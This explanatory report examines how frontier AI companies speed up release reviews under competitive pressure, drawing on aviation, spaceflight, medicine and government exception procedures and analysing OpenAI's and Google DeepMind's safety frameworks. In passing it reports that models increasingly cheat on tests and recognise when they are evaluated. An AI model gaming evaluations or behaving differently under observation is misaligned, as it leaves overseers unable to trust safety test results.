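# Speeding up AI releases under competitive pressure: authorised exceptions, bypassed controls and the record so far

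## Release review and the ways a company can shorten it

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, known as frontier models. Before selling access to a new model or letting most of its own staff use it, each company tests the model for dangerous abilities, adds protections and decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. The company runs most of this review itself. It also loses sales every week the review takes, so competition gives it a constant reason to finish early.

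A company sets the rules for the review in a safety framework, a policy that it publishes. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophes. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The first framework appeared in September 2023, and twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models.

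Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards or stop. A model crosses OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry when it gives a person with only basic training real help in making a known weapon, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. At the higher "Critical" level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release. *Path to Astra*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, announced the company's first model at that level. With the right tools and access, the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

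A company's normal review consists of the tests, reports and approvals that its own rules require before it releases a model or uses it widely internally.

### From late training to the system card

Late in training, the company picks a version of the model as its release candidate. The steps below follow OpenAI's 2025 framework. Other companies name and order them differently, and some frameworks lack one or two of them. OpenAI was preparing another version of its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

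Engineers first run the candidate model through automated tests made up of questions and tasks, and compare its scores with levels they set beforehand. They test a version that rarely refuses, because a model that declines to discuss a pathogen may still be able to explain how to grow it. They also give it the best available tools. The results go into a Capabilities Report.

These scores only approximate the ability that matters, so the company may need to check them with slower laboratory studies, consultations with specialists, and red-teaming, in which experts attack the model to see what they can make it do. Some of the experts come from outside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as organisations whose assessors would work inside OpenAI. Other tests concern alignment, roughly whether the model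 does what people intend when it acts on its own. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed test suites, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour.

Engineers then build and test safeguards. They train the model to refuse dangerous requests, add classifiers (programs that detect misuse so the company can block it), and restrict who may use the riskiest features. A Safeguards Report sets out each route to severe harm, the protection against it, how well that protection worked, and the residual risk (the risk that remains with every safeguard in place).

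Both reports go to a review group. At OpenAI this is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive or a designee makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it. At other companies, final approval comes from executive officers (Microsoft), the chief scientist (Cohere) or the board (Naver), according to the policies METR compared. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

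At launch, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on its safety tests. Most outsiders learn about the review only from this document.

Engineers can run many automated tests at once, but expert studies and repairs are harder to speed up, and nobody knows at the start how many repairs a model will need. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because, its head of safety systems said, it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Two months later, Anthropic gave itself six more weeks to strengthen a new model's safeguards (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Each was a hold, a decision to delay, pause or cancel a release or training run for safety reasons.

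Outside testers work near the end of the release process, and their time is easy to cut. Some told Axios, for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, that they now get days with a model instead of weeks. They often share a single connection with other testers and soon reach its usage limit. Companies give them access voluntarily, and Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed both the short testing periods and the limited access to the testers' dependence on company goodwill.

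Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training, partly because the risks no longer start at public launch. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly names separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and proposes that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks.

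A company can also use a model internally well before releasing it, and can rush it into wide internal use without changing any launch date. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton compared Anthropic's internal and public models day by day from late February to late September 2026 and found the internal ones ahead on average. Brinton proposes allowing companies to use only publicly released models in their own research.

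### What the time is worth

A company earns nothing from a finished model until the model goes on sale, and has already paid for the computing that produced it. Business customers choose a supplier by comparing the models on sale, and may then build their own products around the one they pick. Investors look at the same comparisons before they fund the next round of training. A rival's launch date can therefore change how much a week of testing costs the company, even though the model is no more or less dangerous than before.

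Delaying the internal use of a new model also slows the development of later ones, because staff use new models to help build them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment". According to Johnson, he also suggested that Anthropic would not stand by alone while competitors passed it.

A company can sometimes release faster without reducing safety. Automating a test produces results sooner, and they are as reliable as before if someone still checks the automated test against slower methods from time to time. OpenAI adopted this combination of automated tests and slower checks expressly to keep up with more frequent releases. It also expects most releases to need few new safeguards, because protections that worked for one model often work for the next. But they have to suit the new model: a classifier tested on a model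 that only answers questions may miss misuse of one that can operate laboratory software. Occasionally the faster release is also safer, as when a new version fixes a flaw in the version people are already using.

The risk of shortening a review thus depends on whether the shorter review would miss problems that the longer one would have caught, and the number of days saved is a poor measure of that.

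### Four ways to find three weeks

Suppose a company called Northlake plans eight weeks of review for a model named Heron. One week goes to automated tests, four to an expert study of its biological abilities, two to repairing and retesting safeguards, and one to the reports, the review group and the chief executive's decision. Northlake's rules forbid releasing a frontier model before the biology study is complete, unless the chief executive waives that requirement in writing. Then a rival announces a launch, and Northlake makes Heron's release date three weeks earlier. Staff run tests overnight and reuse a classifier that still fits, which saves one week without weakening the review. The other two weeks have to come out of the biology study.

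The chief executive could sign the waiver. She would then record that the study is half done, limit detailed biology answers to laboratories that Northlake has vetted, and release Heron on the new date. This is *sanctioned acceleration*, which means going faster than normal review allows, with approval from someone authorised to give it. The phrase is a descriptive label, not an established legal or industry term. Organisations speak of waivers, exceptions and fast tracks, and they often attach exception controls, such as written reasons and an expiry date, to keep the decision accountable.

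The product team might instead open access on the new date without anyone's signature, while the biologists are still at work. This is a *bypass*, which means the company releases or uses a model without an approval that its rules require. If Northlake's rules gave a board committee the power to waive review, even a chief executive who ordered the launch alone would be bypassing review. But where the review group only advises, as at OpenAI, an executive who rejects its advice has stayed within the rules, even if the decision is unwise.

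A manager might instead argue that Heron is not a frontier model. If Northlake calls it an "experimental preview" or a minor update of last year's model, the eight-week review never applies. *Reclassification* means avoiding review by declaring that a release falls outside the rules. It is harder to judge than a bypass because every rule needs a boundary and some releases really do fall outside it. For instance, a smaller model derived from one below the danger threshold may add no new risk. It helps to know who chose the label (at OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases), and even more to know whether they chose it before or after the launch date moved.

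Northlake could also make a *rule change*, amending its framework so that the biology study may finish up to sixty days after launch. Releasing Heron before the study is finished would then comply with the framework instead of breaching it. Frameworks have to change as testing methods improve, and a looser rule is sometimes a better one, so an amendment by itself proves little. But the waiver covered only Heron, while the amendment also covers every later model. Outsiders may also learn of the change late. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, gives the company 30 days after a material update to publish the change and its justification.

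In all four cases, customers see Heron go on sale three weeks early. The cases differ in their paperwork, most of which stays inside the company.

### Authorised does not mean safe

The four labels describe who had the right to decide and under which rule, not how dangerous the release was. If Northlake's chief executive signed a valid waiver after the first half of the study had produced alarming results, the release would be authorised but reckless. In the bypass version, the biologists might finish their work two weeks after launch and find nothing wrong.

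A harmless outcome does not show that the shortcut was justified, though. Suppose, for illustration, that the last two weeks of such a study uncover a serious problem in one model out of twenty. A company that always skips those weeks will then look right about nineteen times in twenty, and its staff can cite those good results when they argue for skipping the weeks again.

Even a review with every report and signature in place does not guarantee safety. OpenAI treats the results of any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Chan told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and recognise when they are being evaluated.

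Authorisation also leaves a named person whom others can question and a record they can compare with what happened later. After a bypass, the company may not know how much risk it took.

Evidence about how companies behave under competitive pressure is uneven. Companies' written rules show who may approve what, and laws set out what companies must do or disclose, but neither shows whether companies comply. Aviation, spaceflight, medicine and government have a longer history of formal exceptions, but engineers and doctors often understand the hazards in their fields better than AI developers understand theirs. Formal models can predict what racing companies would do, but the predictions are only as good as the stated assumptions about the companies' incentives. Counts of policy changes include changes to the rules but miss cases where a company bypassed them. Reported cases are the closest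 evidence of actual conduct, but the sample is skewed. Former employees and reporters reveal rushed releases, and companies announce many of their own holds, but a careful exception that caused no trouble is unlikely to become public.

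## How aviation, spaceflight, medicine and government authorise exceptions

Older fields also work to deadlines, and many have written procedures for going ahead before a product has met every requirement. Some of these procedures have failed, and investigators have published far more detail about those failures than any AI company has published about its own releases. The fullest record concerns the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

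### The shuttle's launch constraint

The space shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings at each joint kept hot gas from escaping. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger disaster, traced the disaster to one of these joints. NASA at first listed the joint as having a backup, because it expected the second ring to hold if the first failed. By December 1982, tests had persuaded managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster project, that the metal parts could move apart under pressure and leave the second ring useless. They relisted the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the vehicle.

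NASA required a backup, so the joint needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior headquarters official, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the sixth shuttle flight. Two NASA managers told the Commission that the agency approved the waiver so this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied that the waiver and the flight were connected.

In June 1985, engineers took apart a booster nozzle joint from a flight two months earlier. The first ring had never sealed, and gas had eroded it by 0.171 inches, although they had calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. The second ring had held but was also damaged. In response, Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager at Marshall, imposed a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, this blocked every launch until engineers had fixed the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight.

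Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. A handwritten note on the problem report, which the Rogers Commission read out at a hearing, confirmed that he, as project manager, could lift it. He reasoned that a leak test at higher pressure would now reveal a bad first ring before launch. But NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, and the officials who approved each flight did not know about the constraint or the waivers.

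In December 1985, Thiokol, which built the boosters, proposed closing the O-ring problem while its engineers were still looking for a fix. The engineer who drafted the request told the Commission he did it "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed on 23 January 1986, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Challenger, the seventh flight, launched five days later with no waiver of the constraint on record.

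The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers had advised against flying with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest on any earlier flight. Their managers overruled them after NASA officials objected. Past flights supported the engineers' advice. Heat or gas had affected O-rings on all four flights with joints at 63°F or below, against three incidents in twenty flights at 66°F or above. That night, managers compared only the flights with damage, so they missed the link between cold and damage.

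Mulloy had the authority to grant the six waivers, so they were an authorised way to speed up. His failure to report them to senior managers was closer to bypassing a control, because managers could not object to waivers they didn't know about.

### How a fault becomes normal

Sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger case because she thought managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. Reading the transcripts of the Commission's hearings changed her mind. She said in *Risk in the rules* (Davies, 1996) that what she had taken for violations were "actions completely consistent with NASA rules". Forty years after the accident, she recalled in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* finding that the Commission had misunderstood the language NASA's managers used, and therefore how they made decisions. Her account fits the waivers better than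 it fits Marshall's failure to report them.

Vaughan called the process she found the normalisation of deviance. In *NASA Revisited*, Vaughan (2006) describes how NASA accepted one O-ring anomaly, then more and more, until flying with damaged rings was routine. The first acceptance mattered most. Engineers found damage that the design did not allow for, studied it and concluded that the joint could tolerate it. Later damage then counted as expected, and each safe landing seemed to justify a wider limit. At one stage the case for flying rested on a predicted maximum erosion of 0.090 inches and a laboratory test in which a ring still sealed with 0.095 inches missing, a margin of about 5 per cent.

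Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared these decisions to Russian roulette. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) rejects the comparison, because someone playing roulette knows the gun may fire. NASA's staff judged one launch at a time, and each decision looked reasonable to most of them. A control that banned only knowingly reckless exceptions would therefore have prevented very few of these decisions.

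The Board was investigating the 2003 loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, and its seven crew. Insulating foam had come off the fuel tank at launch and broken the heat protection on a wing. Foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. After a large piece came off in October 2002, managers set the deadline for corrective action after the next flight, then postponed it until after Columbia's. When engineers asked for pictures of the damaged wing in orbit, managers wanted them to show first that the strike was dangerous, which was very hard to do without the pictures.

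Vaughan worked for the Board and wrote a chapter of its report, so the Board's agreement with her theory does not independently confirm it. But the history of moved deadlines and downgraded warnings does not depend on her theory.

### Boeing's 737 MAX and its borrowed examiners

NASA was operating its own vehicle, but a manufacturer needs approval from an outside regulator before its airliner can carry passengers. In the United States, that regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX, but two of the aircraft then crashed within five months, killing 189 people in October 2018 and 157 in March 2019. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down after a faulty sensor reading.

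The majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for eighteen months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists the five causes the investigators identified: production pressure, faulty design assumptions, a culture of concealment, conflicted representation, and Boeing's influence over the FAA's oversight. The production pressure came from competition with the Airbus A320neo, which made Boeing anxious to cut costs and keep to schedule. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the investigators concluded that everyone working on the programme could see the schedule pressure.

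The FAA does not have enough engineers to check every part of every aircraft design, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do certification work on its behalf. This arrangement, called "conflicted representation", is almost universal in aircraft manufacturing. The employees know the aircraft better than an outsider could, but they are paid by a company with a launch date. The FAA's own staff did not reliably make up for this conflict of interest. Investigators found that FAA managers had overruled their technical experts and sided with Boeing.

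The MAX was also formally an update. *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), the preliminary findings of the committee's Democratic staff, describes it as the twelfth derivative of the 737. The FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing certificate. This is lawful and often sensible, since it lets examiners concentrate on what has changed. It becomes dangerous when a change matters more than its label suggests, and an AI company runs the same risk when it calls a new model a minor update.

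Boeing did not need a waiver for any of this. The people with authority to approve the aircraft did so after a review that competitive pressure had already weakened. The case is therefore useful mainly for deciding who should judge an exception, rather than how to grant one.

### Emergency and accelerated routes for medicines

The law gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines in the United States, two ways to let patients use a product before the usual evidence is complete. In both, the FDA decides whether to grant the company's request.

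Emergency use authorisation rests on section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The health secretary must first declare that circumstances such as an epidemic or a chemical attack justify emergency use. The FDA then applies four tests to each product:

- The threat can cause a serious or life-threatening disease or condition.
- On all the scientific evidence available, it is reasonable to believe that the product may be effective.
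- The known and potential benefits outweigh the known and potential risks.
- There is no adequate, approved and available alternative.

The "may be effective" standard is much lower than the standard for ordinary approval, and the conditions on use are meant to compensate. The FDA can restrict who gives the product and who receives it. Patients must be told that the authorisation is for an emergency and that they may refuse the product, and manufacturers must monitor and report harmful effects. The agency publishes its reasons and can revise or revoke the authorisation as evidence arrives. The authorisation lapses when the secretary ends the declaration.

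The covid pandemic tested these provisions. On 28 March 2020, the FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for hospital patients who could not join a clinical trial. It revoked the authorisation eleven weeks later, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work against covid. The decision looks poor in hindsight, but the agency could correct it quickly because the permission was narrow and revocable. The law's expiry mechanism is loose, because the declarations behind the covid authorisations have no fixed end date. They outlasted the general public health emergency, which ended in May 2023.

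Accelerated approval, which dates from 1992, is for drugs that treat serious conditions where the final outcome could take years to measure. The FDA approves the drug on an early sign that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then run a confirmatory trial to show that patients do better.

That second step can take years. The FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011. A confirmatory trial found no benefit in 2019, but the manufacturer contested withdrawal and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. A company already selling a drug has little reason to hurry a trial that might end its sales. Congress addressed this in December 2022 by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before approval, while the company still needs the agency's consent. The law also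 lets the FDA withdraw a drug faster if the trial fails.

### Emergency changes and the federal AI waiver

Companies that run large computer systems handle exceptions every week. Under ITIL, a widely used body of guidance on managing IT services, a normal change to a live system is assessed, scheduled and approved. If a system is down or attackers are exploiting a flaw, waiting for the next approval meeting may do more damage than a hasty repair. The organisation then uses an emergency procedure that lets a small group, often called an emergency change advisory board, approve the repair within minutes or hours. Engineers test what they can, prepare a way to undo the change, and complete the paperwork afterwards. The organisation later reviews whether the repair worked and whether the emergency was real.

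The last question matters because staff who have planned badly can use the emergency route to get approval faster. Counting emergency changes helps to expose this, since a team that declares an emergency every week either has serious problems with its systems or is using the route for changes that aren't emergencies.

The US government has written an exception procedure specifically for AI. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies, meaning systems that can seriously affect people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before use, an impact assessment, continuing monitoring and human oversight. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of them for a particular system. The officer must first determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of that system and its setting,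 that following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall or would unacceptably impede critical agency operations. The officer must also track waivers centrally and report them to the budget office, and the agency must publish a summary.

This is a more complete procedure than Marshall had in 1985. Its main weakness is that the chief AI officers who grant waivers are also responsible, under the same memorandum, for promoting AI in their agencies, so they have a stake in seeing the system used. The second ground for a waiver is also broad, since an agency can describe many operations as critical. The procedure is less durable than the FDA's. M-25-21 replaced a memorandum only about a year old, and the budget office can replace or rescind it without a vote in Congress. It also doesn't cover national security systems, which excludes much of the Pentagon's effort to adopt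 AI faster.

### Eight controls and the failures they prevent

The eight exception controls below come from more than one field. Some are based on procedures that worked, and others on investigators' accounts of what was missing.

Each exception should have a *named authoriser*, one person who signs for it and whose role is set out in the rules in advance. Before each shuttle flight, NASA collected signatures from all the responsible managers. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that this consensus in effect left no one accountable, since each person could rely on the others.

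Written reasons let other people check the argument for an exception, and stop it from changing later. When NASA waived the backup requirement in 1983, several managers believed that the second O-ring would still work except when manufacturing tolerances were at their worst. Neither the waiver nor the official list of critical parts mentioned this belief, so nobody reading them could have challenged it. A 1988 review, quoted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, found that NASA had few consistent criteria for granting waivers and that the written justifications tended to focus on proving a design safe. Written reasons are more useful when applicants must also give the evidence against an exception.

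*Limited scope* keeps one approval from becoming a precedent. The hydroxychloroquine authorisation covered a defined group of patients, and a doctor could tell who fell outside it. An equivalent authorisation for an AI model would specify the version, the features and the users, so the next model would need its own decision.

An *expiry date* prevents a temporary exception from becoming permanent through neglect, because somebody has to argue for renewing it. Without one, the exception continues until somebody finds the time to argue against it. By the time of the Columbia accident, the shuttle programme listed 4,222 parts whose failure could destroy the vehicle and crew, and it had granted waivers for 3,233 of them. More than 36 per cent of these waivers had not been reviewed in ten years.

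*Substitute safeguards* replace the protection that an exception waives, and they need testing too. Mulloy's substitute was the high-pressure leak test, which probably made matters worse because the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the O-rings from hot gas. As Marshall raised the test pressure on the nozzle joints to 100 and then 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with O-ring problems in those joints rose from 12 to 56 to 88 per cent. Mulloy agreed before the Commission that the test was one cause of the holes.

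An *independent reviewer* prevents people with a deadline from judging their own request. In the US Navy's submarine safety programme, a programme manager can change a safety requirement only if two other bodies agree, one that owns the technical requirements and one that checks compliance. Shuttle managers, by contrast, paid for safety staff out of their own budgets. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended the Navy's arrangement. It also pointed to rocket launches, of which 2.9 per cent failed under the Air Force's independent checks and 14.6 per cent failed in the commercial sector. The gap suggests that independent checks help, but the two groups also differed in other ways, so the checks may not account for all of it.

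*Disclosure* lets the people who carry the risk, or who could stop it, learn about it in time. The Rogers Commission found no system that required all levels of management to consider a launch constraint or its waiver. The head of the astronaut office later called the O-ring joint "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Disclosure can also extend to the public. A company sometimes has good reason to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it has less reason to hide that it made an exception.

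A *later review* keeps people from treating a lucky result as proof that an exception was safe. NASA reviewed the O-rings after damage, but it mostly asked whether the damage fell within earlier experience. The presentation at the July 1985 readiness review left out that the erosion had far exceeded the predicted maximum. A useful review starts from the predictions in the written reasons for the exception and looks for near misses as well as accidents. The reviewers also need the power to end the exception.

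Controls can exist on paper and still fail together, as they did before the Challenger accident. Mulloy was a named authoriser with reasons and a substitute safeguard, and flight reviews continued throughout. The record suggests that independence and disclosure matter most, because without them nobody outside the project could find the errors in the other controls.

### How far the comparison holds

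Airlines and drug companies answer to regulators that can refuse approval. AI companies mostly review their own models, as the shuttle programme did, although governments have begun to intervene. NASA is therefore the closer comparison, which is worrying because the shuttle programme lost two vehicles despite elaborate reviews. The 737 MAX shows that an outside regulator is not always enough, especially if it relies on the company's staff for expertise. Governments that want to check frontier models already face this problem, because AI companies employ many of the people who understand the models best.

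The second difference is that the risk from an AI model is harder to measure. Engineers could recover a booster, open the joint and measure the burn in thousandths of an inch. Drug regulators can compare treated patients with untreated ones. An AI company has test scores and records of misuse, but no established rate at which models with a given score cause a catastrophe. This weakens every control that depends on evidence, because a reviewer cannot easily tell whether a substitute safeguard has made up for a missing test, or what result should count as a failed confirmatory study.

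Even an actual flight record can make a programme look safer than it is. Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle mission. If the true chance of disaster had been one in ten on every flight, the programme would have had about an 8 per cent chance of completing the first 24 safely. AI companies have less to rely on, because each major model is in effect a new vehicle, and a good record with the last one is only limited evidence about the next.

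AI has a practical advantage in enforcing short expiry dates, because a company that runs a model on its own computers can narrow access, switch off a feature or withdraw the model within hours. This works only while the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, to itself. If it publishes them or someone steals them, it cannot recall the copies. An exception for an open-weight release is therefore effectively permanent, even if it has an expiry date.

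The grounds for an exception differ as well. Emergency authorisation exists for patients who face a serious threat, have no adequate alternative and can refuse the product. An emergency software repair addresses damage already happening. A rival's launch threatens a company's sales, while much of the risk from a hurried release falls on people who never agreed to it. Under their frameworks, some AI companies now count a competitor's conduct as a reason to relax their own safeguards. Neither section 564 nor M-25-21 lists commercial competition as a ground for an exception.

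## What AI companies' published rules allow

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats a competitor's conduct as a ground for weaker safeguards, within limits. It also sets out who may decide what, which helps distinguish an authorised shortcut from a breach. Version 2 dates from April 2025, though most of the document goes back to 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was preparing a rewrite in August 2026, but its announcement about Astra that September still linked to the April 2025 version.

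### Who decides at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group first reads the Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a danger threshold, or ask for slower expert studies. If the model has crossed one, the group uses the Safeguards Report to judge whether the protections "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It can find the protections sufficient, ask for more evidence, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a different kind of release.

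None of these findings stops a launch, because the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The same person appoints the group's members, for one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". It also says leadership can decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster".

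OpenAI's board can reverse a decision or order a different course, which is the only power in the framework that overrides the chief executive. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see how the process works and demand reports. The board does not have to approve a launch beforehand, and if it reversed a decision after OpenAI had published a model's weights, the company could not recall the model.

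OpenAI gives employees a smaller check. They can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information, and report suspected violations, which OpenAI promises to investigate. An engineer can therefore find out that the group advised against a launch. The officials who signed off on each shuttle flight had no similar way to learn about the launch constraint on the O-rings.

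These powers make it hard for a chief executive to break the rules on substance. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, but it sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently" and leaves it to the chief executive to accept the remaining risk. A critic could say that launching despite a finding of insufficient safeguards breaks the promise, but OpenAI could reply that the framework expressly lets leadership reject recommendations.

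The procedural duties are firmer. Every model the framework covers must undergo the automated tests before release, and staff must send the results to the group. Skipping either step would be a clear bypass, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

### The fast-track clause and the real shortcuts

Version 2 contains a clause headed "Fast-track" for the rare case that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. Staff can then ask the Safety Advisory Group to process a report urgently, and the chair works with leadership on an immediate response. If users found a way around the safeguards on a released model's biology answers, the clause would let the group deal with the problem at once. A rival's launch date, which caused the rush at Northlake, does not qualify, and the clause does not remove any test or report.

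The routes to a faster launch lie elsewhere, starting with the question of what the framework covers. It applies to a new or updated release that has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold, unless an existing Safeguards Report already deals with the risk. OpenAI's examples include:

- every frontier model that it plans to release;
- agents that substantially advance the frontier, even if only its own staff use them;
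- major changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

A product team in a hurry can therefore argue that the model has no plausible chance of reaching a threshold, or that an old Safeguards Report still applies. Either may be true, and reusing a report that still applies saves engineers from needlessly retesting the same classifier. But the team makes both arguments before anyone has fully tested the model, and the Safety Advisory Group settles doubtful cases only if someone refers them to it.

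A footnote in OpenAI's rules covers the large class of models that are derived from other models. Engineers often make a new model by training a small one to imitate a large one (distillation), by training an existing model further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or by storing an existing model's weights less precisely so that it costs less to run (quantisation). If OpenAI has found the original model to be below the High threshold, models derived from it ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that capability has risen significantly.

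This is sensible for quantisation, which seldom makes a model more capable, but less convincing for fine-tuning, which is usually meant to make the model better at something. OpenAI does bring a derived model back within the framework if its capabilities increase by an "unexpectedly significant" amount, but staff who skip the tests are less likely to discover such an increase. The footnote will matter less as parent models become more dangerous. A model distilled from Astra, for example, cannot use it and would have to rely on an existing Safeguards Report or go through review.

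The most direct shortcut is the power of OpenAI's chief executive to decide without the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI's word "filibuster" suggests that the power is meant to solve a real problem, that the group could block a launch forever by never reaching a view, but the chief executive can use it even when there is no deadlock. OpenAI sets no minimum time for the group to read the reports, and does not require the chief executive to record why the decision couldn't wait. For major releases, it does promise to publish its reasoning, with redactions where necessary.

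A company can also speed up its internal use of a model, and OpenAI's requirements for this depend on the type of danger. For a model at the High level in biology, OpenAI requires strong security controls but requires protections against misuse only before external release. For a model at the High level in cybersecurity, it requires protections against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. A model at the High level for self-improvement helps each OpenAI researcher about as much as a very good mid-career engineer would. OpenAI lists only security controls as a requirement at that level, although such a model would speed up the development of later models.

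The strictest rule in the document applies at the Critical level, where OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. Version 2 does not specify them. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. But *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published eleven days after concluding that Astra might have reached it, still described the update as planned. The post did announce stricter monitoring and isolation for Astra. Version 2 doesn't state where OpenAI must specify its Critical safeguards, so an outsider cannot easily tell whether a blog post is enough to end the halt.

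### Lowering safeguards because a rival has

A marginal-risk clause lets a company lower its safeguards because a rival has already released something comparably dangerous. OpenAI's version applies when another developer's system has High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may change the level of protection that it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

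- OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The argument for such a clause is that strict safeguards achieve little if an attacker can get the same help from another company's model. The safeguards still inconvenience honest users, such as biologists whose questions a classifier wrongly blocks.

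How far this holds depends on whether the two companies' safeguards fail in the same places. Suppose a rival's safeguards let through 20 per cent of dangerous requests and OpenAI's let through 1 per cent. OpenAI then relaxes its own until they let through 15 per cent, which is still better than the rival. If every request that gets past OpenAI's safeguards would also have got past the rival's, an attacker who tries both models still succeeds 20 per cent of the time. If the failures are independent, the attacker's success rate rises from about 21 per cent to 32 per cent. In that case, OpenAI would have met the third condition while making the world noticeably more dangerous.

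Most of the protection therefore comes from the first condition, which is also the hardest to check. OpenAI would need to know how the rival's safeguards fail, and companies rarely publish that. The third condition prevents OpenAI from making its safeguards weaker than the rival's, so the clause cannot by itself cause companies to keep weakening their safeguards in turn. But it does let the least careful developer of a comparable model determine how far OpenAI can lower its own. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its safeguards if the rival repairs or withdraws its model.

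Another provision could have a similar effect with less publicity. When the Safety Advisory Group makes its ordinary judgement about whether safeguards are sufficient, one of the four things it considers is the baseline risk from other companies' models, and none of the three conditions applies to that judgement. The text can be read to let OpenAI count a rival's weak protections in a routine release decision without announcing an adjustment. It can also be read more strictly, so that the baseline only informs the group's estimate of risk and OpenAI must still use the adjustment clause to reduce the required protection.

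Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April as version 3.1, includes other companies' conduct as one factor in deciding whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable, rather than covering it in a separate clause. The reasoning is that if similar models are already public and have few protections, Google's release probably adds little risk. Google does not promise to announce when it relies on this factor, or to stay safer than the rival concerned. It may also accept a level of security for its model weights that matches what others apply to similar models.

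Google argues in its introduction that some protections have much less social value unless the whole industry adopts them. That is a fair description of protections against misuse, since attackers can choose the least protected model. The argument is weaker for a model that misbehaves on its own, because a rival's badly controlled model does not make Google's any safer. Google seems to recognise this. When it lists the factors for deployment safeguards on models that can accelerate AI research, it leaves out the comparison with rivals and considers the model's own tendencies instead.

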